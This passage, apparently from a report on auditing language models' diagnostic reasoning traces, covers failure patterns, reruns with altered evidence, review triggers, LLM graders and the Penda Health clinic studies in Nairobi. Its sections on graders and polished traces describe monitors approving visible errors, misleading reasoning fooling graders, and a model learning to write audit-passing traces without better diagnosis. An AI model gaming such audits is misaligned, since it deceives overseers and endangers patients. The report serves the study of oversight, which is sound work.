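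The auditor then gives reviewers each trace with only the patient's record as it stood when the model answered, to reduce hindsight bias. This won't completely hide whether a diagnosis was right, because a good doctor will recognise some wrong diagnoses unaided. The auditor can measure this by asking reviewers, after they code each trace, to guess whether the diagnosis was right. If they usually guess correctly, their suspicions may have influenced the coding.

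Two people code each trace independently against written rules. Kenaston and colleagues developed their rules by reading GPT-4's responses until they found no new kind of error in 25 consecutive responses. Rules probably work best when they concern something a reader can point to in the text. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had 108 physicians judge whether visit records from clinics in Nairobi contained errors. The physicians had training and an example for every point on the rating scale, but their kappa for diagnostic errors was only 0.23. Kenaston's reviewers answered narrower questions about the text and reached at least 0.85, though the two tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

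Next, the auditor compares how often each pattern occurs in wrong and right diagnoses. Suppose the reviewers code 200 of each and mark an ignored contrary finding in 120 of the wrong ones (60%) and 60 of the right ones (30%). The pattern is a failure signature because it is twice as common in wrong diagnoses. In this sample, two-thirds of the traces with the pattern are wrong, but only because the auditor chose equal numbers of each. If 5% of diagnoses are wrong in ordinary use, fewer than 10% of the traces with the pattern will be wrong.

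Finally, she reruns flagged cases with altered evidence, because a pattern in the text may have had no effect on the diagnosis. If a trace ignored a finding that contradicted the diagnosis, she can make the finding more extreme and see whether the answer changes. She also needs to rerun the original case, and a version with a harmless edit, to see how much the answer varies anyway. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used harmless edits as controls, such as reordering the fields of an order or adding a trailing zero to a number.

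A doctor should then judge whether any change in the answer matters to the patient. Xu and colleagues report that two clinicians reviewed answers that had changed after a clinically meaningful edit. The clinicians judged 17% to 33% of the changes harmful, and agreed that 13% were harmful.

### A trace event for each pattern

Terms such as anchoring describe a way of thinking, which nobody can observe in a trace. So for each pattern, the auditor needs an event that two people, or a program, could record consistently.

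| Pattern | Event to record | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Premature closure | The leading diagnosis stops changing, and the model stops seeking evidence, before the evidence is sufficient | Feng's team tested when models submitted an answer; locating the moment within a trace is a proposal |
| Anchoring | A later finding contradicts the leading diagnosis, but the trace never mentions it | Wu's team tested how many of all the findings a trace mentioned; counting only contrary findings is a proposal |
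| Confirmation bias | Every question after the first diagnosis tests only that diagnosis | Proposal by Chouayfati and colleagues |
| Overconfidence | The trace expresses no doubt, although repeated runs give different diagnoses | Zhang's team tested hedging and repeated runs separately; combining them is a proposal |
| Failure to abstain | The trace notes that decisive information is missing, but the model still gives a diagnosis | Handler's team tested answers; the trace event is a proposal |
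| Trace and answer disagree | The trace settles on one diagnosis and the answer gives another | Proposal, based on one case in Moëll's study |

To record premature closure, the auditor needs to know when the leading diagnosis stopped changing and when the evidence became sufficient. Suppose a model can receive the chest-pain case in four stages: the history, the normal first tests, the relief from the antacid, and a second troponin test that comes back high. Its leading diagnosis is a heart attack after the first stage and reflux after the second and third. If it then recommends sending the man home without the second troponin test, its diagnosis stopped changing two stages before the evidence would have been sufficient.

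The timing of the last change of diagnosis would be misleading by itself. A model that suspected a heart attack from the start and never changed its answer would have reached its final diagnosis even earlier, but it would be right, and it might have kept testing alternatives.

Xu and colleagues tested a related measure within traces. They cut each trace to its first 25%, 50% or 75%, had the model continue from each cut, and counted the questions on which it gave its original answer at least once. For nine of the 11 open models, this happened on 64% to 93% of questions. The measure can't yet serve as a sign of premature closure, because a question counted even if the model repeated its original answer only when given 75% of the trace, and because committing early may be reasonable on exam questions, which supply all the evidence at once.

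To check for anchoring, a doctor should list the contrary findings in each case before anyone reads the trace. Otherwise reviewers might judge a finding important only because the trace left it out. An omitted finding may still have influenced the model, which is another reason to rerun the case.

To detect confirmation bias, Chouayfati and colleagues propose using a standard database of medical concepts to match the model's questions with diseases. This method could also flag sensible behaviour, because a doctor who strongly suspects one dangerous disease should ask several questions about it. An auditor would need to check how often models that reach the right diagnosis ask equally narrow questions.

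### Choosing which traces to read

An auditor who has found a failure signature can use it as a trigger for review, as hospitals use unplanned returns to the emergency department. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 traces and 5% of them lead to a wrong diagnosis. The trigger flags 60% of those traces and 10% of the rest.

| | Wrong diagnosis | Right diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 950 | 1,250 |
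| Not flagged | 200 | 8,550 | 8,750 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,250 flagged traces, 300 (24%) are wrong. A random sample of the same size would contain about 63 errors. A doctor who spends five minutes on each trace, as the physicians in Marks's study typically did on each visit, would find an error every 21 minutes with the trigger and every 100 minutes without it.

These rates are invented, and real triggers may do worse. If Moëll's length threshold worked as well here as it seems to have on R1's exam answers, it would flag about 2,800 of the 10,000 traces, and only about 13% of those would be wrong.

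The yield also falls as models improve. If only 1% of the diagnoses were wrong, the trigger in the table would flag 60 traces with a wrong diagnosis and 990 with a right one, so fewer than 6% of the flagged traces would have a wrong diagnosis. A hospital with a very accurate model would therefore need a much more specific trigger.

The trigger misses 200 errors, so an auditor should also read a random sample of unflagged traces. A sample of 500 would contain only about 11 errors, but this is enough for a rough estimate of how many the trigger misses.

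### Can another model do the reading?

Kenaston and colleagues had three language models grade GPT-4's responses to the breast and pancreatic cancer notes. The graders were reasonably good at detecting that a response contained an error, but they gave the same label as the human reviewers for only 25% to 35% of the 120 responses with errors. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each type of error changed the range to 28% to 44%.

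The team therefore proposes "reasoning audits", in which models screen the responses and experts review those the models flag. This division makes sense because a trigger only has to find suspicious traces, not name the bias. The screening would still produce false alarms, since the graders using the first method reported errors in 5% to 13% of the responses that the human reviewers had passed. All three graders are old models, so newer ones might do better at both tasks.

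Written rules may help automated graders as well as people. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at identifying faulty traces when it had a list of known errors. The traces came from programming, mathematics and chemical engineering, so the result may not hold for medicine.

Ghafouri examined what information a grader needs, using runs in which an AI agent looked up results and placed orders in a simulated medical record system. Ghafouri planted one error in each of 416 runs, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check, and paired each faulty run with its correct original. Six openly available models then graded the runs.

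The main measure was discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs a grader flagged minus the share of matching correct runs it flagged. A grader that flags everything scores 0. The table shows average results for the six models under the same instructions.

| What the grader saw | Discrimination when the error left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination when the error changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
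|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus data from the record system | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Data from the patient's record helped graders a great deal, while the agent's reasoning didn't help. When the agent had misreported a clinical value, adding its reasoning lowered discrimination by 0.18. The reasoning may have made the false value look established, though Ghafouri doesn't test that explanation. Graders also sometimes noticed an error and approved the run anyway. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri examined, the grader wrote that the reported value contradicted the record.

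An auditor should therefore give every grader the record as well as the trace. She could also have one grader assess the case without the trace, to check whether persuasive reasoning is causing the others to miss errors.

Simple programs can catch some errors that language models miss. In Ghafouri's study, a rule-based checker caught every skipped laboratory check but no wrong medical codes. A majority vote of the six graders caught every wrong code but only 35% of the misreported values. Together, the checker and the vote caught 97% of the planted errors. This figure is a poor guide to how often the checker raises false alarms, because Ghafouri had used the same checker to select the correct runs.

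Ghafouri also calculates that 63% of warnings from the strongest grader would be real if 5% of runs contained an error, and 25% would be if 1% did. Those figures are much better than the 24% and 6% for the invented trigger. But real diagnostic errors would probably be harder to detect, because the test errors were planted one at a time in otherwise correct runs, and a wrong patient number is easier to verify than a poorly supported diagnosis.

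Success with medication orders may not carry over to diagnosis. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 49 studies of automated graders, and none tested them separately on diagnosis, prognosis, treatment and the coordination of care.

A hospital can test a grader on known failures before relying on it. *CLExEval* (2026) collected 142 evaluations in which experts had given a model's work a low score, and measured how often four graders approved that work even when given the correct diagnosis. The hospital would also need examples of good reasoning, because a grader that rejected everything would pass this test perfectly.

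### Audits in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, which sends a clinician's notes to GPT-4o for comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Three studies have examined the tool in real care, but none reviewed reasoning traces.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) came closest to such an audit. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024, reading both the clinician's notes and the full text of GPT-4o's advice. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%), and clinicians followed 67 of these at least in part. In 37 cases, the advice left out a critical alternative diagnosis.

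The physicians rated 37 of the 115 as major safety concerns, but one reviewer accounted for ten of those. When the team re-examined the major concerns, many turned out to be judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes, and few involved new harmful advice. GPT-4o may have deferred to the clinician or made the same mistake independently. An auditor could check by deleting the clinician's plan from the notes and rerunning the case.

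Korom and colleagues, a team from Penda and OpenAI, studied a later version that checks the notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Physicians rated 5,666 visit records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. The study did not audit the model's output, because the physicians rated the clinicians' work.

The study did test the signals as a trigger, though. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of the visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis, 35% of those with a yellow one and 21% of those with a green one. The signal was informative, but a hospital that read only the red cases would have missed many errors. For the choice of tests, the signal was uninformative, because the error rates were similar for red, yellow and green (29%, 33% and 31%).

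Penda also ran the tool silently for clinicians who didn't have access to it, and logged the signals they would have received. An auditor could test a new trigger the same way before anyone changes their behaviour in response to it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The difference was not significant, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician the estimate slightly favoured the tool. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

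An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the outputs that had produced red signals in the trial and judged 4.2% of them somewhat or clearly unsafe. The panel didn't review green signals for safety, so its review can't show how often the tool failed to warn about a dangerous error.

### Hidden traces and changing models

A clinical tool may not produce a trace. Penda chose GPT-4o over a reasoning model partly because clinicians needed a response within seconds. When a trace exists, the developer may hide or summarise it. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, the responses shown to users left out misleading cues far more often than the full traces did.

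Without full traces, an auditor can still record which questions the model asked, which tests it requested and when its diagnosis changed. She can also rerun cases. Xu and colleagues reran cases on three commercial models whose traces they didn't have, but they could measure only changes in the answers. A hospital that wants to audit traces should ask for access to them before buying a tool.

Developers also update their models often, and a pattern that predicts errors in one version may not predict them in the next. Agweyu and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, similar to the safety monitoring of new drugs. A hospital should store the model version, instructions and settings with each trace, because nobody can rerun the case properly without them.

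Repeating the comparison after every update would require many cases. If 5% of diagnoses are wrong, the hospital needs about 1,000 cases with known outcomes to find 50 errors. If 60% of those errors show a pattern, the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 74%. By the time the hospital has collected enough errors for a precise estimate, the developer may have replaced the model.

### Missing outcomes and polished traces

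The audit depends on knowing which diagnoses were wrong, but clinics often don't find out. Korom and colleagues had no follow-up information for about 60% of patients. If a patient gets worse and goes elsewhere, the auditor may count a wrong diagnosis as right.

Patients' behaviour can also mislead when used in place of the correct diagnosis. In the same study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. The researchers suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the drugs they expected. A trigger based on patients seeking further care could therefore miss cases where a clinician gave in to a patient's wrong idea.

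Agweyu and colleagues achieved better follow-up in their randomised trial. Research assistants phoned patients after three and 14 days and kept trying those who didn't answer, and the trial lost fewer than 1% of patients to follow-up. But this takes a lot of staff time, and two weeks is too short to reveal a missed cancer. An auditor could follow up a random sample this thoroughly, which would give less biased results than partial information about everyone.

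Finally, traces may become more polished once someone scores them. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable when people aim for a good score on it. Korom and colleagues raise this possibility for clinicians' notes. Clinicians with AI Consult had 12.7% fewer treatment errors in physicians' ratings and 21.5% fewer when GPT-4.1 graded the notes. The clinicians had been receiving feedback from a similar model, so they may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly.

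Training could have a stronger effect on traces. If a developer rewards a model for traces that pass an audit, the model may learn to add a sentence dismissing a heart attack without becoming better at recognising one. The audit would then be about as uninformative as R-IDEA scores were for o1-preview.

Keeping the audit's rules and cases out of training would reduce this risk. Reruns are also harder to pass with polished text alone, because the diagnosis itself has to respond to the new evidence. The auditor can check for polishing by comparing how often each pattern appears with the error rate over time. If ignored findings become rare in the traces but the model makes just as many wrong diagnoses, the traces have probably improved more than the reasoning has.
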